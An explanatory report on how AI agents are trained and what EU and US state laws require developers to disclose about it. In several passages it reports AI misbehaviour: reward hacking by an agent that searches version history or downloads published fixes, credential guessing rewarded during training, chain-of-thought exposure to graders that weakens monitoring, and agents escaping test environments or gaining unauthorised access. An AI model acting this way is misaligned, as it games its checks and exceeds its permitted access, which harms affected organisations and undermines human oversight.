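# Mandatory disclosure of how AI agents are trained, and the case for withholding dangerous training methods

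## How an AI agent is trained and what can be disclosed about it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by acting on a computer. It runs commands, edits files or clicks through web pages, reads the results and picks its next step. Turning a language model into an agent takes extensive training, much of which developers keep confidential. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require developers of the most capable models to disclose some information about how they build those models. Some researchers and developers argue that detailed training methods should stay unpublished because they would help others build dangerous systems.

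### The stages of training

Developers start with pretraining. They run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, the aim is to maximise

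$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

averaged over all the texts in the collection. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Pretraining leaves a model with broad knowledge and no particular tendency to follow instructions.

Post-training covers everything the developer does after that to make the model useful, safe or able to act. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies worked examples, each an instruction with a good response, and trains the model to predict tokens as before, but scores only its predictions of the response. For an agent, each example is a recording of a whole task, including the commands used. The developers of IQuest-Q1, a model for command-line work, scored predictions of the model's replies and tool calls, but not of the user's instructions or the tools'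 output. According to *IQuest-Q1* (2026), they trained on more than 290 billion tokens this way, in two stages. The recordings can come from another model. *Orchard* (2026), which presents an open-source training framework, describes a small model fine-tuned on the work of a "teacher" model.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the environments and tasks used in RL. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository, a copy of a travel-booking site or a spreadsheet program. It fixes which actions the model can take and what each action does. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which is the program or model that scores the attempt.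 Some people in the industry use "environment" more loosely to mean one task and its container.

Fine-tuning needs only one good recording of a task, while RL needs several attempts at the same task with different results, plus a grader the developer can trust. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean towards fine-tuning because large-scale RL is hard to get working.

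### One bug, four attempts

For example, a model might be trained to fix a Python project in which a date function gives the wrong answer in leap years. The environment is a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system, with the project's code inside. The model gets the bug report. It reads some files, runs the function, changes a line, runs whatever tests it can find and submits its change. The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them failed before the change and should now pass, and the others passed before and should still pass. The reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

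Now suppose the model makes four attempts and one succeeds. The average reward is 1/4. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with that average, so the successful attempt counts as 1 − 1/4 = +3/4 and each failure as 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 (some versions then rescale these numbers). Training makes the steps in the successful attempt more probable and the steps in the failures less probable. When all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why developers care so much about how difficult a task is. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a task to yield at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

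Real training runs repeat this on a large scale. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports software-repair training with batches of 16 tasks and 64 attempts at each task, or 1,024 attempts per batch.

Developers hide the tests because a model that can see its grader may learn to satisfy only the grader. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), the developers told the model to test its own solution before submitting, then scored the submission on hidden cases. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to build web pages and adds a way to measure this problem. The model can run a lenient check on some qualities of its page, while stricter graders run outside its container, where it cannot reach them. The developers track the average visible score minus the average hidden score on the measures that both sets share. If that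 gap grows, the model is fitting the visible check.

Hidden tests do not stop every shortcut. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent, trained on bug-repair tasks, that sometimes looked up the fix instead of working it out. It searched the project's version history for the corrected code, downloaded the original source from GitHub, or installed the published package and read that. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the reward without doing the work. In response, the team disabled the version-control commands, hid the history folder and blocked network access except to approved services. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

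### What a training record holds

A developer's full record of such a run would begin with the sources of the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples and the tasks. He and colleagues took their tasks from SWE-smith, a public collection of 59,136 bugs that its makers planted in 128 real Python projects.

The next items that could be disclosed are the environments, the grader code, and the harness, which is the software that passes the model its prompts and carries out its commands. These parts are expensive. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for most tasks, about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and, in one case, around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product as complex as Slack. A lab pays four or five times more for exclusive use of an environment than for shared use. Some labs build their own, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, since a list of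 environments shows fairly directly which skills a developer wants its model to learn.

The record also includes the algorithm and its settings, where small choices can matter. In the coding runs of He and colleagues, one attempt often became several training samples, 2.4 on average, for instance when the harness summarised a long conversation and started afresh. Suppose a successful attempt, scored 1, splits into three samples and a failed one, scored 0, stays whole. Averaging over attempts gives (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, but averaging over samples gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4, so the way attempts are split changes what counts as better than average. He and colleagues thought averaging over attempts was the principled choice. When they made that change alone, the best score on their validation tasks was 33.1%, compared with 35.0% without it. The score rose to 38.2% only when they also changed how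 they averaged the training loss. This is one model on one set of tasks, and the differences are modest, but it is a representative example of agent-training know-how, meaning the methods, environments, graders and settings that turn a language model into a system able to carry out long tasks by itself.

Infrastructure is the system that runs many environments at once and keeps the processors busy. He et al. wrote theirs in about 3,500 lines of code, and it ran roughly twice as fast as a set-up that waits for the slowest attempt to finish before each update. The record should also include the amount of computation: the type and number of chips, how long they ran, and how much energy they used.

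*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) provides a checklist for much of this. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of which concern what goes into building a model. Of those 34, 12 cover data acquisition, nine cover computation and three cover training methods. None explicitly mentions environments or graders, although a thorough answer on training objectives would have to include them.

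Finally, developers can disclose faults in the training setup. Of the SWE-smith tasks, 18,033 had no problem statement, and 1,265 lacked the code the agent was meant to repair. *IQuest-Q1* gives a rule for sorting failures before they affect training. If the model made the mistake, the attempt counts. If the environment broke, the developers leave the attempt out of the update, and if the grader broke, they stop using the samples.

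Some training faults affect how the finished model behaves. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that some computer-use environments had inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that related reward hacking then appeared in environments outside the training set. Anthropic audited every environment of that type and removed the affected ones from future runs.

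An earlier fault concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic disclosed that graders had been able to see this reasoning in about 8% of the RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A model that is rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Outside researchers used the disclosure in an Alignment Forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, to argue that Anthropic's checks were inadequate. They estimated that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have exposed the error. A commenter doubted that the error had any effect, because the tasks were mostly things like office work, where the score should depend on the result alone. The reply was that a grader might well mark down a stated intention to cheat. Outsiders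 would need the reward code to settle whether the error had an effect.

### Naming, description and recipe

Disclosures differ in their level of detail. Naming tells the reader that a step took place. A description explains how the step works in general, and a recipe gives enough to repeat it. Here is the bug-repair training of He and colleagues at each level, condensed and in the voice of a developer:

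| Level of detail | The same RL step |
|---|---|
| Naming | We trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. |
| Description | The model repaired bugs in copies of real software projects. Tests scored each attempt, and training favoured the attempts that passed. We blocked internet access so that the model could not download the answer. |
| Recipe | We started from the open model Qwen3.5-9B and the SWE-smith tasks. We dropped tasks with no problem statement, a missing code branch or more than 200 tests. We ran the model four times on each remaining task, kept the roughly 5,000 with mixed results and added 1,000 that it had failed every time. We trained with GRPO in the mini-SWE-agent harness, averaging both reward and loss over whole attempts, with version control disabled and the network blocked. The code and scripts are public. |

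With that recipe and what they call modest computing resources, He and colleagues raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing, from 41.8% to 56.4%.

Published documents fall at all three levels. The general account of training in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names post-training in one sentence, as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the company's stated values. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also names part of the training when it mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding RL. The model works in containers, where it must inspect logs, run tests, edit files and submit patches, and on self-contained programming problems its reward depends on the share of hidden tests it passes.

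Wan and colleagues' three methods indicators follow the same steps. They measure whether the developer discloses every stage of training, whether it clearly describes the objective of each stage, and whether it releases code that a third party could use to train the model.

Each item in a document has its own level of disclosure. For example, Anthropic's card names the training and describes the credential-guessing fault. An exact number is also not enough to reproduce a training method. Knowing that a batch held 16 tasks with 64 attempts each is much more useful to someone who already has the tasks, graders and software than to someone who has none of them.

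### Who receives the information

A developer can disclose to the public, to regulators, to downstream providers or to outside evaluators.

Members of the public, including journalists, researchers and people whose work went into the data, want to know what a company did so that they can judge it and object. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, for example, lists kinds of data and broad size ranges, such as more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images. It mentions that OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data on real-world knowledge work, but it does not describe environments or graders.

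Regulators want the information to check whether a developer has met its legal duties, and to step in if it has not. Downstream providers, companies that build products on another company's model, need to know what the model can do and where it fails.

Outside organisations that evaluate a developer's models or practices want to know whether the developer's safety tests measure what they appear to measure. For example, an evaluator who reads a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent needs to know whether graders ever saw that reasoning in training. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of its models with and without training against harmful behaviour, and acknowledges that these evaluators, rather than its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents.

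Information disclosed to the public is also available to every competitor. A regulator or an evaluator can keep a document confidential if the law allows it and nobody leaks it.

The same passage can help both those who want to check a developer's work and those who want to copy it. An evaluator can use the list by He and colleagues of the ways their agent cheated to know what to look for in other agents, and a rival can use it to avoid having to find those leaks one at a time. The description of the chain-of-thought fault, however, helps readers judge how far to trust the model's written reasoning but teaches a rival very little about building an agent.

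Developers withhold material for both commercial and safety reasons. When Anthropic asked one of its models to review part of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card before publication, its instructions ruled out "competitively sensitive information" and anything that would draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model. The second restriction addresses information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it blocks some requests for help with building frontier models because it worries about speeding up other developers whose systems would pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards."

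A disclosure that lets outsiders check a developer can also help others copy its methods. How often this happens depends on how detailed the disclosure is and who receives it. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which parts of a training record a developer must hand over, to whom, and in how much detail.

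## What European law asks developers to record, and who may see it

The European Union made these choices in its AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has placed duties on providers, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers. National regulators, which the Act calls national competent authorities, may also need some of the providers' information when they check a high-risk product built on another company's model.

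### What each group receives

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires a different document for each group of readers. Under point (a), the provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Point (b) requires separate information for downstream providers. Under point (d), the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

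Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Providers must record their data, computing resources and energy use. They must also describe the design of the training process, which is the item that matters most for agents. This description includes the "training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". For an agent trained with RL, a full description would at least explain how the provider scored the agent's attempts.

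The wording still allows a short answer. The annex requires a "detailed description" of elements such as the model's architecture and licence, but only "relevant information" about its development. All of it need only be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

Downstream providers receive less information. Annex XII entitles them to information about the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and licence, how to connect it to other software, and the type, origin and curation of its data. The list does not include training methods. The model's provider must also give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. In the case of the environments that rewarded Anthropic's model for guessing login credentials, a company building a browser assistant could argue that a tendency to guess passwords is a limitation it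 needs to know about, but it would have a weaker claim to an account of the training that caused it.

### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow an approved code or a European standard must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) includes a form for the documentation that Article 53 requires, with boxes showing who may receive each item.

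The form has two rows on the training process. The first requires "a general description of the main steps or stages", including techniques, key design choices, assumptions, what the model is designed to optimise for and the relevance of different parameters. The second requires the provider to explain how and why it made its key design choices. The recommended lengths are 400 and 200 words respectively. Both rows are marked as information for the AI Office and national authorities, but not for downstream providers.

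The table below compares those rows with others in the form, and adds what the public learns from the separate summary of training content.

| Item | AI Office, on request | National authorities, through the AI Office | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training process (400 words) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons for design choices (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected data, including methods for making synthetic data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | No | Sources only, in varying detail |
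| Data curation, such as cleaning and filtering (300 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No | One of three broad ranges for each kind of data |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | To the nearest order of magnitude | No | No |

Oliver and Bommasani's 78-word sample answer for the training process describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then goes through post-training "on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", or ten passes over the data. That is a fair outline of how developers made early chatbots. The sample doesn't mention environments, tools or graders, so a developer of agents has to decide how much to write about them.

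Here is what a truthful answer might look like for an invented agent:

> We trained the model in three stages. In pretraining it learned to predict the next token of text and code, in one pass over the data. In supervised fine-tuning we used recordings of completed tasks, some by contractors and most by an earlier model of ours, and trained the model to predict only the replies and tool calls in them. In reinforcement learning, which used about a third of all training computation, the model attempted tasks in simulated workplaces made up of code repositories, copies of websites and office programs. We built about half of these environments and bought the rest. The model made many attempts at each task, and training made the steps of above-average attempts more probable. Hidden tests scored the coding attempts, and a second model scored finished office documents against a written checklist.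 We rewarded completing the task and penalised actions that the user had not authorised. We dropped tasks that the model always passed or always failed. During training it learned to look up published fixes for some bugs, so we blocked its network access and removed the affected tasks. In about 2% of office tasks, a configuration error let the second model see the reasoning that the trained model wrote before answering. We corrected this midway through training and did not repeat the earlier part. The settings that mattered most were the number of attempts per task and the limit on an attempt's length. Raising that limit improved results on long tasks more than adding new tasks did.

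This takes about 250 words, so the recommended length is enough for a real description. An official who read it would know to ask how the developer had tested for leftover effects of the configuration error. A rival would learn little from most of it, because it contains no tasks, grader code or settings. But the last sentence could save a competent team an expensive experiment, although the rival would first have to obtain a confidential document.

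The developer could also write: "We post-trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on coding and computer-use tasks to make it more useful as an agent." This description is equally true and about as detailed as the sentence on post-training in the form's own sample. It arguably doesn't meet the requirements of Annex XI, since it gives no design choices and says little about what the training rewarded. But the form does not prohibit it, and the AI Office would have to request the document before it could object.

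A developer who signs the Code must have this documentation ready when the model goes on the market, keep it current, and keep earlier versions until ten years after that date. An investigator can therefore read what the company wrote at the time. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely and do serious damage, for example to public health or security. For these models, the second section of Annex XI requires a "detailed description" of measures for adversarial testing and of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The grammar is loose, but RL that turns a language model into an agent is plausibly an adaptation of this kind, in which case a general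 description of it is not enough.

The requirement is narrower in the Code. For this part of the annex, the Transparency chapter refers to Measure 10.1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues prepared for systemic-risk models. Measure 10.1 requires detailed descriptions of the architecture, how the model fits into larger systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations. The developer must therefore describe in detail how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, because that training is a safety mitigation. Training a model to repair software for hours at a time is not a safety mitigation, and no other item on the list clearly covers it. The AI Office could still ask for details of that training, because following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

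The same chapter requires a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office receives without having to ask. The provider must normally submit it by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days late. Under Measure 7.1, the report contains a high-level description of how the provider developed the model, "including its training method and data", and how these differ from those of its other models. For example, a company that had doubled its use of RL between two models would have to mention the change, but not the settings it used.

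Other parts of the report may contain more about agent training:

- The provider must outline the "techniques and assets" it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems. A competitor might value this more than an account of the past.
- It must report changes that affect the wider risk landscape. The examples in Measure 7.5 include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities, and a chain of thought that has become harder for humans to read.
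- It must describe the limitations of its safety mitigations. The chapter gives the example of training on examples of bad behaviour that makes later bad behaviour harder to detect.

If the chain-of-thought fault that Anthropic disclosed arose in a new model today, it would probably belong under the second or third of these headings.

Providers must update the report if further post-training materially changes what the model can do or tends to do and the change undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they must generally send an update at least every six months. Smaller companies may give less detail.

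A provider may also have to disclose training details to the AI Office after a serious incident. If the incident is a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, the provider has five days to send a first report. It must later add an analysis of the root cause, including the factors that contributed to the model's harmful outputs. That analysis should cover a badly designed reward if it was one of those factors.

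### What may be left out, and from which version

A provider must give the AI Office its Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that bind the provider require them. The chapter makes no exception for passages that are commercially sensitive or that describe methods that would be dangerous if misused.

The public version contains much less detail. Under Measure 10.2, providers publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They need not publish one for a model that meets the chapter's criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing reference model. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the mitigations at a high level, but it does not have to include the training method.

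Samwald and colleagues allow removals from the public summary either to avoid undermining safety or security mitigations or to protect "sensitive commercial information". Neither ground quite matches the worry that a published training method could help someone else build a dangerous agent. The first would cover an explanation of how to get around a model's refusals, but not a well-designed set of environments for long hacking tasks, since publishing the environments would leave the provider's own safeguards intact.

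This gap may not matter much in practice, because a set of environments like that is almost certainly commercially sensitive, and the provider can also argue that publishing it would not reduce systemic risk. But a developer that withholds a method for safety reasons can cite commercial sensitivity instead, and readers of the summary cannot tell which reason applied. Elsewhere the chapter does treat disclosure as a possible danger. It generally forbids providers from delaying an outside evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days, but allows a longer delay when publishing the findings "would materially increase the systemic risk".

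### The public summary of training content

The summary that Article 53(1)(d) requires is the only document about training that every provider must publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, including post-training, alignment and fine-tuning. The summary is mainly meant to help people exercise their legal rights, such as copyright holders who want to know whether a company used their work. The Commission deliberately protected "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models" from disclosure.

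So the template covers data, while much of what matters in agent training is software and scoring rules. Parts of an agent's training do fit into its sections:

| Material used in training | Section of the template | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of tasks done by another company's model | Synthetic data | The model's name, if it is a general-purpose model on the market |
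| Recordings made by the provider's own unreleased model | Synthetic data | Information about that model, with a general description of its training data in some cases |
| Scores from a model acting as grader | Synthetic data, as AI feedback | Which model it was, or information about it, but not its instructions or checklist |
| Tasks written by hired professionals | Other sources | A narrative description |
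| Tasks licensed from the company that owns them | Commercially licensed data | That such licences exist, and whether the data is text, images or another type |
| A public collection of tasks | Publicly available datasets | Its name and a link if it is large, otherwise a general description together with other small datasets |
| Programs that test the model's code, and the environment's own software | None | Nothing |

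The definition of "large" excludes most task collections. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used for training. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. SWE-smith, the collection of bugs that He and colleagues used, has 59,136 tasks, which would have to average about five million tokens each for the collection to qualify. Size in tokens is a sensible measure for finding copied books but a poor one for RL, because a small set of tasks can change what a model can do.

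The template's section on synthetic data covers training on the outputs of "another AI model", but in RL a model learns largely from its own outputs. A provider could mention these in the catch-all section for other sources, which refers to "human generated data through reinforcement learning". The template has no question, however, about how many tasks the model was trained on, what the environments simulated or what earned a reward. It also exempts providers from describing data selection intended to increase the model's capability.

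A provider can therefore fill in the template correctly and reveal almost nothing about how it trained its agent. OpenAI, for example, was able to leave environments and graders out of its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open-source models from points (a) and (b), so they need not prepare technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. To qualify, the model's licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Exempt providers must still publish a summary of the training content. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

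None of these conditions concerns training. A developer that releases its weights with two pages on architecture and usage qualifies if it uses a suitable licence. So does a research team like that of He and colleagues, which also publishes its code, scripts and choice of tasks. The AI Office loses very little by exempting the research team, because its officials can read the training method online. If the first developer is exempt, nobody outside the company need ever have a written account of its methods and design choices. A developer that explained its training in full but kept its weights private would get no exemption.

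The exemption therefore spares some developers who publish a great deal, but it makes the most difference for those who release a model and explain little. There is still a reasonable case for it, because anyone can run and test open weights, and small teams would find the paperwork a burden. The AI Office can also still demand documentation for the most capable open models, because the exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models. But it loses information about the weaker ones, and testing their weights is a poor substitute because it shows how a model behaves but not which rewards made it behave that way.

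If a company builds agents on top of an open model and changes the model enough to become the provider of a new one, the Code limits the company's documentation to the modification. A company that added agent training to a plain language model would therefore document only that training.

### Confidentiality, requests and fines

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a provider has drawn up, or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The article does not fix how detailed this additional information can be, so the AI Office could ask for the grader code if it suspected that a provider had misdescribed its rewards. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A panel of independent scientific experts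 that advises the office can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons.

Article 78 requires the recipients to keep the information confidential and to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests. The protection for security interests would cover a hazardous training method even if the method had no commercial value. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must secure it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

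These rules only partly address the fear that dangerous training methods will spread. They forbid officials to publish the methods but cannot guarantee that nobody will steal them, and each copy held outside the company adds to the risk of theft. Keeping most documentation with the provider until someone requests it reduces that risk, but it also means the AI Office may know little about a model's training until it has a reason to ask.

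Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores an information request, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A company that left RL out of its account of an agent's training would be taking a real risk, but one that described it in a single vague sentence would have a better defence, given the sample in the Commission-backed form.

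### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not use these powers during the first year of the rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties.

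Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It also contacted developers that had not published the training content form. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers had provided only cursory information or none, so even the least demanding disclosure duty was not working well.

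The next requests followed security incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesperson said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

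*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible reason for doubt is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer might argue that an agent in a test environment was still at that stage. The question also matters for training disclosure, because a company can train a powerful agent and use it internally for months before selling it. The Code's safety chapter covers development before release, but only for companies that have signed it.

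In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Of the questions made public so far, this one comes closest to training methods, because a complete answer might have to explain whether the developer's graders had rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. None of the published accounts mentions a request for environments, grader code or RL settings.

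The AI Office also has to decide how much to trust developers' answers. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing use and evaluation results. An entry on agent training would be harder to verify than either, because an official would need to compare it with training logs and reward code that only the developer has.

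On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

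## What California, New York and Illinois require

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so some states have written their own rules. California, New York and Illinois each have a safety law for developers of the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI, groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws share most of their wording, and none requires a developer to explain how it trained a model. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data but no other part of training.

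### Which models SB 53 covers

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six operations for each weight and each token. A developer that trains a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens therefore uses about

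$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, which is just under the threshold. If it then spends $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations on RL, the total reaches $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and the law applies. An agent can cross the threshold in post-training even if the language model it started from was below it.

A small company that adds agent training to someone else's open model is probably exempt. Its model may count as a frontier model, because the computing power counted includes the original training run. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", and the small company has used very little.

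Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. If so, SB 53 did not require transparency reports for most of that year's Claude models, however capable they were.

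California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition so that it fits models at the frontier, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a given model. Outsiders mostly can't verify this at present, because only the developer knows exactly how much computation it used.

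### What developers must publish under SB 53

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving one of the developer's models contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

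The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased weights, and the risks from using models inside the company. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in a system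 card.

No clause requires the developer to disclose how it trained the model. The part of the law on frontier models mentions training only in its definitions and in the instructions for reviewing them. A developer could publish a complete report on an agent without mentioning reinforcement learning.

Some information about training could still come out indirectly. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that graders will never see a model's written reasoning, because it relies on that reasoning to monitor the model. If a configuration error exposes the reasoning to a grader, the developer has broken its own framework, and the state Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that knew about the error and still cited the model's harmless-looking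 reasoning as evidence of safety would have trouble defending that claim. But a developer that had made no promises about graders, and no claims that depended on what they saw, would not have to disclose the error.

If employees who work on these risks have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or break the law, they can also tell the Attorney General about its training practices, and the company may not retaliate against them.

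Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must also send it confidential reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. One type of incident is especially relevant to agents. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A badly designed reward could cause such behaviour, but the developer only has to report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The European Code of Practice, by contrast, requires a root cause analysis.

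One earlier version of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed both requirements before the bill passed.

### AB 2013 and the twelve questions about data

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California to post documentation about the data used to train it. It has no threshold for computation or revenue, so it also covers models too small for SB 53. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

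California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items that the documentation must include. The table below shows how a developer might answer them for an invented agent's RL tasks, assuming the tasks count as data.

| Required item | Possible answer for the RL tasks |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public code repositories, contractors and two environment suppliers |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It teaches the model to repair software and use office programs |
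| Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | 10,000 to 100,000 tasks |
| Types of data points, or of labels | Written instructions, with tests that mark each attempt as a pass or fail |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Yes |
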